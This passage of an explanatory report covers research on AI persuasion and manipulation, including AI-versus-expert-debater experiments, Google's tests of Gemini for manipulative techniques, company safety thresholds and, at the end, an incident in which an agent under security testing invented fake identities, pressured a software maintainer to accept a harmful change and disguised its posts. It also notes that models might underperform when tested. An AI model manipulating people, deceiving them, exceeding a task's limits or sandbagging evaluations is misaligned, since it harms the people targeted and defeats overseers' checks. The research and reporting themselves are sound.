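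The trend across the industry is less clear. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, varying which way the user leaned, and found no rise in sycophancy over time. Vladimir Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models and found that sycophancy was one of three that had grown. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* (2026) that OpenAI now wants ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong, but this stated aim doesn't show whether ChatGPT does so.

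A more capable model is better at recognising when a user is mistaken and at judging what that user would like to hear, so whether it corrects or flatters the user depends on what its developer rewards. Averages can hide harm to the people most at risk. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained would have looked harmless in a survey of typical users, because it behaved badly with only one user in fifty. To find such behaviour, testers would have to compare how a model answers different kinds of people, and a more capable model would need fewer clues to tell those people apart.

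## The contest between AI and expert human persuaders

Sycophantic chatbots influence people mostly by agreeing with them, but chatbots can also be instructed to change people's minds. Researchers have compared these chatbots with professional persuaders. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which humans and AI models tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

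### The scale and the control chat

In the first three experiments, each participant answered three questions about a British policy proposal. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more agreement. The participant then exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and answered the questions again. The persuader was either an AI model or a person, and the researchers did not tell the participant which.

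People's answers can shift between two surveys even if nobody tries to persuade them, so the researchers had a control group chat with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. They measured persuasion as the difference between the two groups' final scores, adjusted for each person's starting score. If people who began at 40 ended at 54 after a persuasive conversation and at 41 after the control chat, the effect would be 13 points, about what the AI models achieved. The table gives the results in points for four groups of humans.

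| Human persuaders | Preparation or experience | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | The best tenth of 1,154 entrants, after four rounds | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of issues and about eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, and typically 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

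All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The top performer in every group except the ordinary people won £1,000. The six AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to rely on facts and evidence.

Even the highest estimate for an individual human in the first two experiments, 9.9 points, was four points below the AI average. The estimation method pulls extreme results towards the group's average, so it could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. But when the team removed this adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone.

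AI's lead was larger among people who were initially less favourable to the proposal and those who knew less about it. The results apply only to written conversations between strangers. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers. People whose audience already trusts them, such as doctors writing to their patients, might do better.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues then invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, to help them catch up with the AI. The debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's views, and look up what the AI would have said at any point.

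After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19 per cent longer and made 54 per cent more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which was not statistically significant. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after.

A debater typically took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

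This suggests that the AI won by delivering more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 added about as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40. After the team allowed for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders did not clearly differ in persuasive effect.

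Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points out of 100. Their sense that it understood them fell by only about 7 points. But the limits changed the AI's speed, the length of its messages and the number of claims it made at the same time, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the claims. Someone who receives 300 words in an instant may also have less chance to think of objections than someone who waits a minute and a half for 50.

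A regulator could impose the same limits as a safeguard. They would probably work on these models, which were about as persuasive as coached debaters when both wrote the same amount, but they would work less well on more capable ones. A model that chose better arguments could win in 50 words, and even a slowed AI can talk to a million people at once.

### Training for persuasion and the loss of accuracy

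The instruction to rely on facts came from an earlier, larger project. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. They compared the effects of a model's size, training, instructions and knowledge of the user.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points to a model's effect. What developers did to a model after its initial training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, had effects of 8.6 and 11.8 points.

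The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's view. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's view most. Dezfouli and colleagues had similarly joined a predictor to an adversary, but that adversary could only choose when to give rewards and could not make arguments. The method raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a strong persuader without going through a large company or its safeguards. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

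Of eight sets of instructions, the one telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points. Telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could had an effect of 8.3 points, and telling it to reframe the issue in moral terms had a smaller effect than that.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that AI will find each person's weak spot. But the models were given only what participants thought about the issue and why. Some versions added nine facts, such as age and political party. Irene's pension provider knew that she opened the app late at night after markets fell. The experiments did not test that kind of knowledge, or what a model might learn about someone over months.

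The models also became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The team assessed 466,769 claims using an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, and found that 81 per cent were accurate. When told to supply facts, the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

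The falsehoods may not have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it became no more persuasive, though the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, a likely explanation for the loss of accuracy is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. This loss is not inevitable, since some models in the 2026 contest were more accurate than the human persuaders, but a developer who rewards only persuasion has no reason to prevent it.

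### Whether a flood of facts is manipulation

Rational persuasion depends on people being able to examine the reasons they are given. Someone who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes is free to examine them but doesn't have time. If 19 per cent are inaccurate, as in the 2025 experiments, about seven of the 37 are wrong, and the listener has to work out which ones.

Participants in the 2026 contest were bad at detecting inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. People who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned a lot, as did people who heard more accurate ones.

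Whether this bypasses people's reasoning depends on why more claims persuade more, which Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot determine from their data. Each claim may add a little weight, as evidence should, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Both would be ordinary persuasion if the claims were true. But people may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. A persuader who relied on that would be bypassing their reasoning even if every claim were correct.

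Klenk's account is clearer about the chatbot that drafts 12 replies and sends the one with the highest predicted effect. This is manipulation on his view, because the selection ignores whether a reply gives the listener a good reason. The same would be true of a debater who will use any argument that wins. Deception is harder to establish, because a model may produce an error without anyone intending it. A campaign that knew 30 per cent of its chatbot's claims were wrong and used the chatbot anyway would have a much weaker excuse.

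This case differs from a good textbook because it involved falsehoods and people lacked time to check the claims. A large volume of information is not manipulative in itself. A developer could have the chatbot cite a source for each claim, let people read at their own pace, and send them corrections the next day. Any remaining effect would be better evidence of rational persuasion. These changes would not cover techniques such as fearmongering, which Google counts directly when testing its Gemini models.

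### Whether people also give money

Changing a survey answer costs participants nothing, so Hackenburg and colleagues used real money in their fourth experiment. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

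Compared with a control chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did also gave larger amounts.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the result overstates AI's ability, because decisions about fractions of a pound may reveal little about real donations. Linch works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. AppcoUK's record supports the objection. The firm raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 people, or about £36 each, and those donors spent their own money, whereas participants in the experiment gave up part of a bonus they had just received. The experiment compared AI and canvassers fairly, since both faced the same easy task, but it cannot show which would raise more when people give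 from their household budgets.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

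More of the effect remained at shorter follow-ups. In the 2025 project, GPT-4o's effect after one month was 36 to 42 per cent of its original size. The decline suggests that one conversation rarely changes a political view permanently, but it does not show what repeated conversations would do. People talk to chatbots far more often than they meet canvassers, so a persuader with regular access could renew the effect as it faded.

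### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The most encouraging evidence that AI persuasion can last comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4. According to Linch's summary, their belief fell by 20 per cent, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the reduction was still there two months later. The study didn't compare GPT-4 with human persuaders, but Linch notes that earlier attempts to weaken such beliefs had been far less successful. Later work has repeated the result, with an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

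This is the strongest case for letting AI influence people. The participants held beliefs that were probably false, and the chatbot answered them with evidence. If the evidence was accurate, they ended up better informed in a way they had no reason to object to. A patient chatbot with broad factual knowledge can also address the specific details that convinced someone, which few friends or relatives could do.

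In a 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues found that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether their persuasion benefits people therefore depends on what the operator asks the model to argue and how truthful the model is, and listeners can do little to check either.

*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* raises a different objection, that short-term changes in attitude are too limited a measure to explain how this kind of persuasion works. A person whose confidence has dropped from 80 to 64 still thinks the theory is more likely true than not, and may go back to the friends and websites that first convinced them.

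### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion outside the laboratory without telling the people involved. They used anonymous accounts to post arguments written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Linch, the accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98 per cent of the forum's real users did.

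The researchers had not asked the forum's users for consent, and the accounts used false identities. One posed as a victim of rape, another as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These personas gave the arguments a false authority, since readers may trust a victim's testimony more than a program's. Invented identities are plainly deceptive, unlike errors in a long list of facts. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

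Linch considers the experiment unethical but argues that the lack of consent makes it more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will not ask for it either. OpenAI had previously tested GPT-4o on similar material, and contractors' ratings of its arguments placed it at about the 78th percentile of human writers. The gap between the two results could mean that tests run with consent understate what a model can do. It could also come from how persuasiveness was measured, because how persuasive an argument looks to a rater is a poor guide to whether it changes anyone's mind.

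The experiment is weaker evidence about persuading an unwilling public. People post on r/ChangeMyView because they want to hear opposing arguments, so the researchers had an attentive audience. The accounts also competed with whoever replied, not with experts who had prepared for weeks.

### Attention as a bottleneck

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the laboratory findings but thinks it is harder to get someone's attention or change a view they already hold than to persuade a willing listener. He expects these difficulties to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future.

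Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, built the same point into an estimate of cost. Voters have to receive a message before they can accept it, so a campaign's cost per persuaded voter depends on both steps:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one voter / share of those reached who are persuaded

Suppose a campaign pays $6 to get a voter into a conversation with a chatbot, and one in ten of those voters changes their mind. Each persuaded voter then costs $60. If voters are harder to reach and each conversation costs $12 to arrange, the cost per persuaded voter rises to $120, even though the chatbot is just as persuasive.

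Persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75 by the published estimate, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This saving is seriously limited because campaigns can buy more television advertising far more easily than they can get more people to talk to a chatbot. In the experiments behind the estimate, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested newer models on 19,145 people and found that these were more persuasive than the advertisements. Greater persuasiveness would lower the cost per persuaded voter, but it would not make voters easier to reach.

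### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot does not need to buy attention, and could secretly instruct the chatbot to favour one side whenever a suitable subject came up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service to test how well this would work.

In one study, 3,160 American voters used a chatbot service for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when it could raise the subject naturally. The other users had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of this second group also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

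The hidden persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points after the open conversation and by 1 point after the hidden persuasion, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade, which explains part of the difference. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. This was even though users were paid for using the service at least ten times a week, and the researchers added economic news halfway through to prompt the subject. But even among users who received a persuasive message, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A typical hidden argument was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation, so it could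 not deliver the volume of information that seems to make AI persuasive.

Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old. Among users who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of a persuasive message was 0.14, still well below 0.36. That comparison is less reliable because users' behaviour determined who was in the group.

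Users of the persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its chatbot push harder would risk losing more users. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and the behaviour quickly became news.

Velez and colleagues kept their chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions. A company could train its model to persuade, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, or choose biased sources for it to search. The researchers suggest that outside auditors could check whether a chatbot's answers to the same question change over time. This would catch a change that affects everyone, but it might miss a model that targets a few susceptible people, like the one Williams and colleagues trained.

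### The missing evidence from elections

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for visible results from campaigns and governments using AI to persuade people and found almost none, although such results should already exist if AI can out-argue world champions. In the 2026 American midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it by Republicans. Polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas one would expect them to have underestimated the Republicans if the advertisements had won people over late in the campaign.

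Some campaigns also used chatbots to canvass by text message. One campaign reported that 1.7 per cent of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed in touch for an hour or more. At those rates, contacting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies, of which 170 to 340 would lead to exchanges of an hour or more. According to Tadepalli's evidence, foreign propaganda has done no better. OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used its models described five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread.

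The figures on text messages are the strongest evidence because they measure the bottleneck directly. The election result is weaker evidence because many things move voters in a midterm, and advertisements made with AI lack the back-and-forth that made chatbots persuasive in experiments. The propaganda report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and the most effective ones may be the hardest to catch.

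Linch also gives the lack of visible effects more weight than the laboratory results, and rates current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. This rating covers much more than winning arguments, including holding attention and building relationships. Linch acknowledges that it is uncertain, partly because published experiments lag behind the newest models and may not bring out their full abilities.

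The attention bottleneck is strongest in politics, which people seldom discuss with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that, in one week of September 2026, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. The bottleneck is much weaker for the personal matters on which people already seek advice. If Irene asks a chatbot whether to move her pension, she has chosen the subject, given it her attention and said that she is undecided. Her conversation would be more like a laboratory experiment on persuasion than a campaign text message, and her decision could cost her £900 a year.

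More capable AI might also become better at getting people's attention. The contests with debaters and canvassers could not measure this, because the researchers paid people to take part. Forecasts of superhuman persuasion therefore depend partly on a skill these experiments did not test.

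## Google's test of Gemini for harmful manipulation

The contests with debaters and canvassers measured how far AI could change people's minds, but not how often it used fear, guilt or other manipulative techniques to do so. Google DeepMind has measured both for its Gemini 3 Pro model. In nine studies, Akbulut and colleagues tested the model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health in each country.

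The team uses "propensity" to mean how often the model uses manipulative techniques, and "efficacy" to mean how successfully it changes what people believe or do. Propensity is a proxy for process harm, and efficacy is a proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy is a loose proxy because Gemini argued for one side with some people and the other side with others, and someone it moved towards the safer of two funds may have been no worse off.

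### Two sets of instructions and a set of cards

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups of about equal size. In the techniques group, people talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. In the goal-only group, Gemini had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Conversations with Gemini ran for at least five exchanges. The card group read information cards instead of talking to an AI.

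The cards were also one-sided. In the policy studies, each person saw six cards that either all supported the policy or all opposed it. Gemini was therefore compared with one-sided written information, which is a harder test than comparing it with no information. But a chatbot can also answer questions, so Gemini could outperform the cards without manipulating people.

After giving a final opinion, participants faced two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. The table gives the British amounts.

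| Subject | What people judged | Decision without money | Decision with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | A national policy, such as farm subsidy reform in India | Whether to sign a petition | Whether to donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to divide an imaginary £1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one | Whether to discuss the plan with a professional adviser | Whether to stake a £1 bonus on the plan |
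| Health | Which of two food supplements was better | Whether to consult a health adviser | Whether to give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so in a debriefing. The petition and the campaign group always matched the participant's final opinion, so these decisions tested whether people would act on a view they already held.

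### Effects in finance, policy and health

Akbulut and colleagues recorded whether people crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side Gemini or the cards favoured. For people who started neutral or on that side, the researchers recorded whether their view grew stronger. Neither measure accounts for the size of the change, so a move from 49 to 51 counts as changing sides but a move from 10 to 45 does not.

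They compared the groups by odds ratios. If *p* is the share of people who change sides, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and

odds ratio = [*p*(AI)/(1 − *p*(AI))] / [*p*(cards)/(1 − *p*(cards))]

If 20 per cent changed sides after reading cards and 40 per cent after talking to Gemini, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.67, giving an odds ratio of about 2.7. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The next table shows where the differences between the groups were statistically significant.

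| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| View grew stronger | Both AI groups beat the cards | Both AI groups beat the cards, and the techniques group did best | The goal-only group did worse than the cards |
| Changed sides | Both AI groups beat the cards | Both AI groups beat the cards | Only the techniques group beat the cards |
| Petition or advice | Both AI groups beat the cards | No difference | No difference |
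| Money | No difference | Both AI groups beat the cards | No difference |

Gemini's effect was clearest in finance, where it also persuaded more people to stake their bonus. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people understand the technical details better than cards could. If so, the effect on these investors was partly beneficial.

People may be easier to manipulate about their health than Gemini's weak results suggest. The health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, which left Gemini less room to improve on them. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious, and a model without that caution might do better.

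Results also differed by country on every measure. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half of the comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. In the policy and health studies, participants in India were more likely to sign, seek advice or give up money, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. A test that measured only the opinions of British and American participants would have missed this.

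However, these comparisons pooled the groups within each country, so they show how often people changed their views or acted, but not how much more Gemini influenced them than the cards did. Indians may have been more willing to sign any petition, regardless of whether they were given Gemini or the cards.

### How often Gemini used manipulative techniques

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model read Gemini's replies in the policy studies and label any use of eight techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They checked these labels against several thousand human annotations.

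Gemini used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3 per cent of replies in the techniques group and 8.8 per cent in the goal-only group. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning other groups. A goal alone was therefore enough to produce some manipulation, even when Gemini was told not to deceive.

Manipulative techniques that appear in 8.8 per cent of replies can affect many conversations. If each reply had the same independent chance of containing one, a user would have a 37 per cent chance of meeting at least one over five replies (1 − 0.912⁵). At 30.3 per cent per reply, the chance would be 84 per cent.

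### Why counting techniques is a weak safeguard

Gemini used manipulative techniques more than three times as often when told to, but in the policy studies this did not make it significantly more successful. With the same instruction, it did better on one measure in finance and at getting participants to change sides in health. The team did not count techniques in the finance and health conversations, so it is unclear how much more often Gemini used them there.

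People were less likely to change their views or act as Gemini urged in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their views where it maligned other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. The appeals to fear and guilt may have put people off, or Gemini may have used them when people were already resisting. The correlations don't show which explanation is right, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made.

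These results suggest that training a model to stop using fear and guilt might not reduce its influence on people, and might even increase it. The count of manipulative tactics would still fall sharply, so the developer might report that the model had become safer.

A count also covers only the techniques on its list. The pension provider's midnight stories would be counted as appeals to fear. But if its system instead sent Irene a cheerful message about the expensive fund's best years and left out the charges, it could use none of the eight techniques, and she might still move her money. The count would also leave out the hidden goal, which is what makes the message untrustworthy.

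This weakness would matter more with a more capable model. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to use gentle discouragement, which their filter did not flag, and a model with better social skills could find many more methods that no list includes. Training a model to lower the count would favour those methods.

Counting is still useful for detecting process harm because a developer can do it before release and without volunteers. Efficacy has the opposite flaw because it includes people who changed their minds for good reasons, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

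Neither measure isolates successful manipulation. To do that, researchers could give two groups the same arguments and add appeals to fear for only one group. Any difference in outcome would then come from those appeals.

### The threshold in Google's safety framework

Google uses these measurements to decide whether a model needs special safeguards. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets critical capability levels, abilities that could lead to severe harm without precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in the framework's third version, on 22 September 2025.

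A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below the level, so that a model does not pass the level unnoticed between assessments.

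The first major test came two months later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in the UK, in which Gemini 3 Pro outperformed information cards on most measures. It used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was instructed to, but it was not significantly better at changing people's beliefs or behaviour. The company concluded that the model was not close to the alert threshold.

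Google based that conclusion mainly on efficacy, because the framework covers harmful outcomes. This avoids the main weakness of counting manipulative techniques. However, a study of several hundred people can miss a modest improvement, and several of these in a row could add up to a large one. Comparing every model with the same cards on the same tasks would show the total improvement.

It is hard to say what result would count as reaching the level, because the framework puts no number on "substantially" and experts must judge what a £3 donation implies about severe harm. Google DeepMind calls both the level and its assessment exploratory.

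Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, kept the definition but recommended stronger protection against theft for models that reach the level. The new standard, security level 2+, is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google DeepMind argues against costlier protection, saying that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

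The same revision added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that could evade human control, but not manipulation. A model that could cheat many people out of modest sums might therefore not reach any threshold in the framework until the expected harm became severe.

Before publicly releasing a model that reached the manipulation level, Google would have to add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It may also consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a single decision, because withholding one model achieves little if people can use another. But if every company reasoned this way, each could release a highly manipulative model because the others had.

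Google has continued to assess manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, devotes about 14 pages to it, including threat models and testing by outside organisations. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse describes tests of those safeguards for cyberattacks and weapons, but not for manipulation.

### How other companies treat persuasion

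In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Google's. The framework had originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models' ability to act autonomously. The revised version tracks only risks that meet several conditions, including that the harm is severe, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its guidelines for how models behave, investigations of misuse, and its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning.

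OpenAI and Google both treat harm from persuasion as slower than harm from a weapon. OpenAI took this as a reason to stop tracking persuasion as a severe risk, while Google kept a threshold for it and recommended only moderate security. Slower harm gives society time to respond only if someone notices it, and regular testing before release is one way to do that. Some effects are also hard to reverse, such as those on an election, which a country can't easily rerun.

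Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which serves the same purpose, had no threshold for persuasion in its 2025 versions. The company has instead published research on persuasion, including a 2024 comparison of arguments written by Claude models and by people, and the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. The approach of Elon Musk's company xAI is closer to Google's, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cybersecurity.

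A threshold does not guarantee that a model will refuse to manipulate people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether new models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. The researchers did not need tricks to get round its safeguards.

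Outside testers working with Google had reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model. According to Google DeepMind, they sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and damage to democracy, and few of its replies were overtly harmful. The two tests measured different things. A polite, well-argued case for an extreme position is an attempt to persuade, but a system that checks for overt harm might not flag it.

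Google's threshold also measures how much a model can change people, whereas Kowal and colleagues tested whether a model would try to. A model might not be persuasive enough to reach Google's threshold and could still help an extremist group write to thousands of people. Google says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) that it tests safeguards on subjects such as terrorism and child safety separately.

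### What paid volunteers cannot reveal

Researchers aren't allowed to cause volunteers real harm, so Akbulut and colleagues used imaginary funds and small bonuses in the finance study. People might examine an adviser's claims more carefully if their own savings were at risk, which would make Gemini less effective than the study suggests. But they might also be more frightened, and so easier to push into a bad decision. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

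The setting also removed some ordinary protections. In the policy studies, participants had to stay in the browser window, so they couldn't check whether the campaign group existed. Participants also had no reason to ask a friend about a supplement they would probably never take. Irene, by contrast, could phone her daughter before moving her money, and she might change her mind if she waited a week.

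Each participant had one conversation with Gemini, which had no earlier information about them. Google's threshold refers to changes "over the course of interactions", which could include months of advice from a chatbot that keeps a record of everything a person has told it. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the subjects they did not test, along with highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people. People in these situations may be the easiest to harm, and researchers also have the strongest ethical reasons not to experiment on them.

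King says that Google is exploring how to ethically test conversations about deeply held beliefs, and plans to study audio, video and AI agents. Testing more people would not by itself fill these gaps. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that the institute has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, but its finding that AI outperforms human experts also comes from short text conversations.

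The ethical problem gets worse as models improve. A model that reached Google's threshold could, by definition, change people's behaviour in ways that cause severe harm, so no responsible ethics committee would let researchers demonstrate this on volunteers. The researchers would have to infer the model's ability from small effects on minor decisions, and nobody knows whether such effects grow steadily with the stakes.

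Simulated people can't suffer harm, but they may behave differently from real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, Gemini used manipulative techniques more often, whether or not it was told to.

A more capable model might also recognise that it was being tested and perform below its ability. If it held back with volunteers, it would appear to be below the threshold, however persuasive it was elsewhere. The report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this possibility in its assessment of weapons risks, but not in its assessment of manipulation.

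In all nine studies, the researchers gave Gemini its goal. They did not test whether a model with an ordinary task, such as fixing a piece of software, would start manipulating people because they stood in its way.

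## An AI agent that put pressure on a software maintainer

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, the model tried to deceive a real person who maintained an open-source software project, and whose role included deciding which outside changes went into the program. Mythos 5 had proposed a harmful change. Although nobody had instructed it to influence anyone, it created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve the change.

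### What the agent did

Mythos 5 was working as an agent, meaning it chose and carried out its own steps using software tools. Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

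AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes how the agent treated a public software project, unrelated to the test, as a possible way into the network. The agent researched the people who ran the project, invented several identities, and used them to urge a maintainer to accept its change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. It also sent messages and files directly to people to persuade them to run its code.

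The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases the attempt nearly succeeded and only human vigilance stopped it.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most as part of one sustained effort, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that such actions affected real people or organisations in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

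### Influence as a means to another goal

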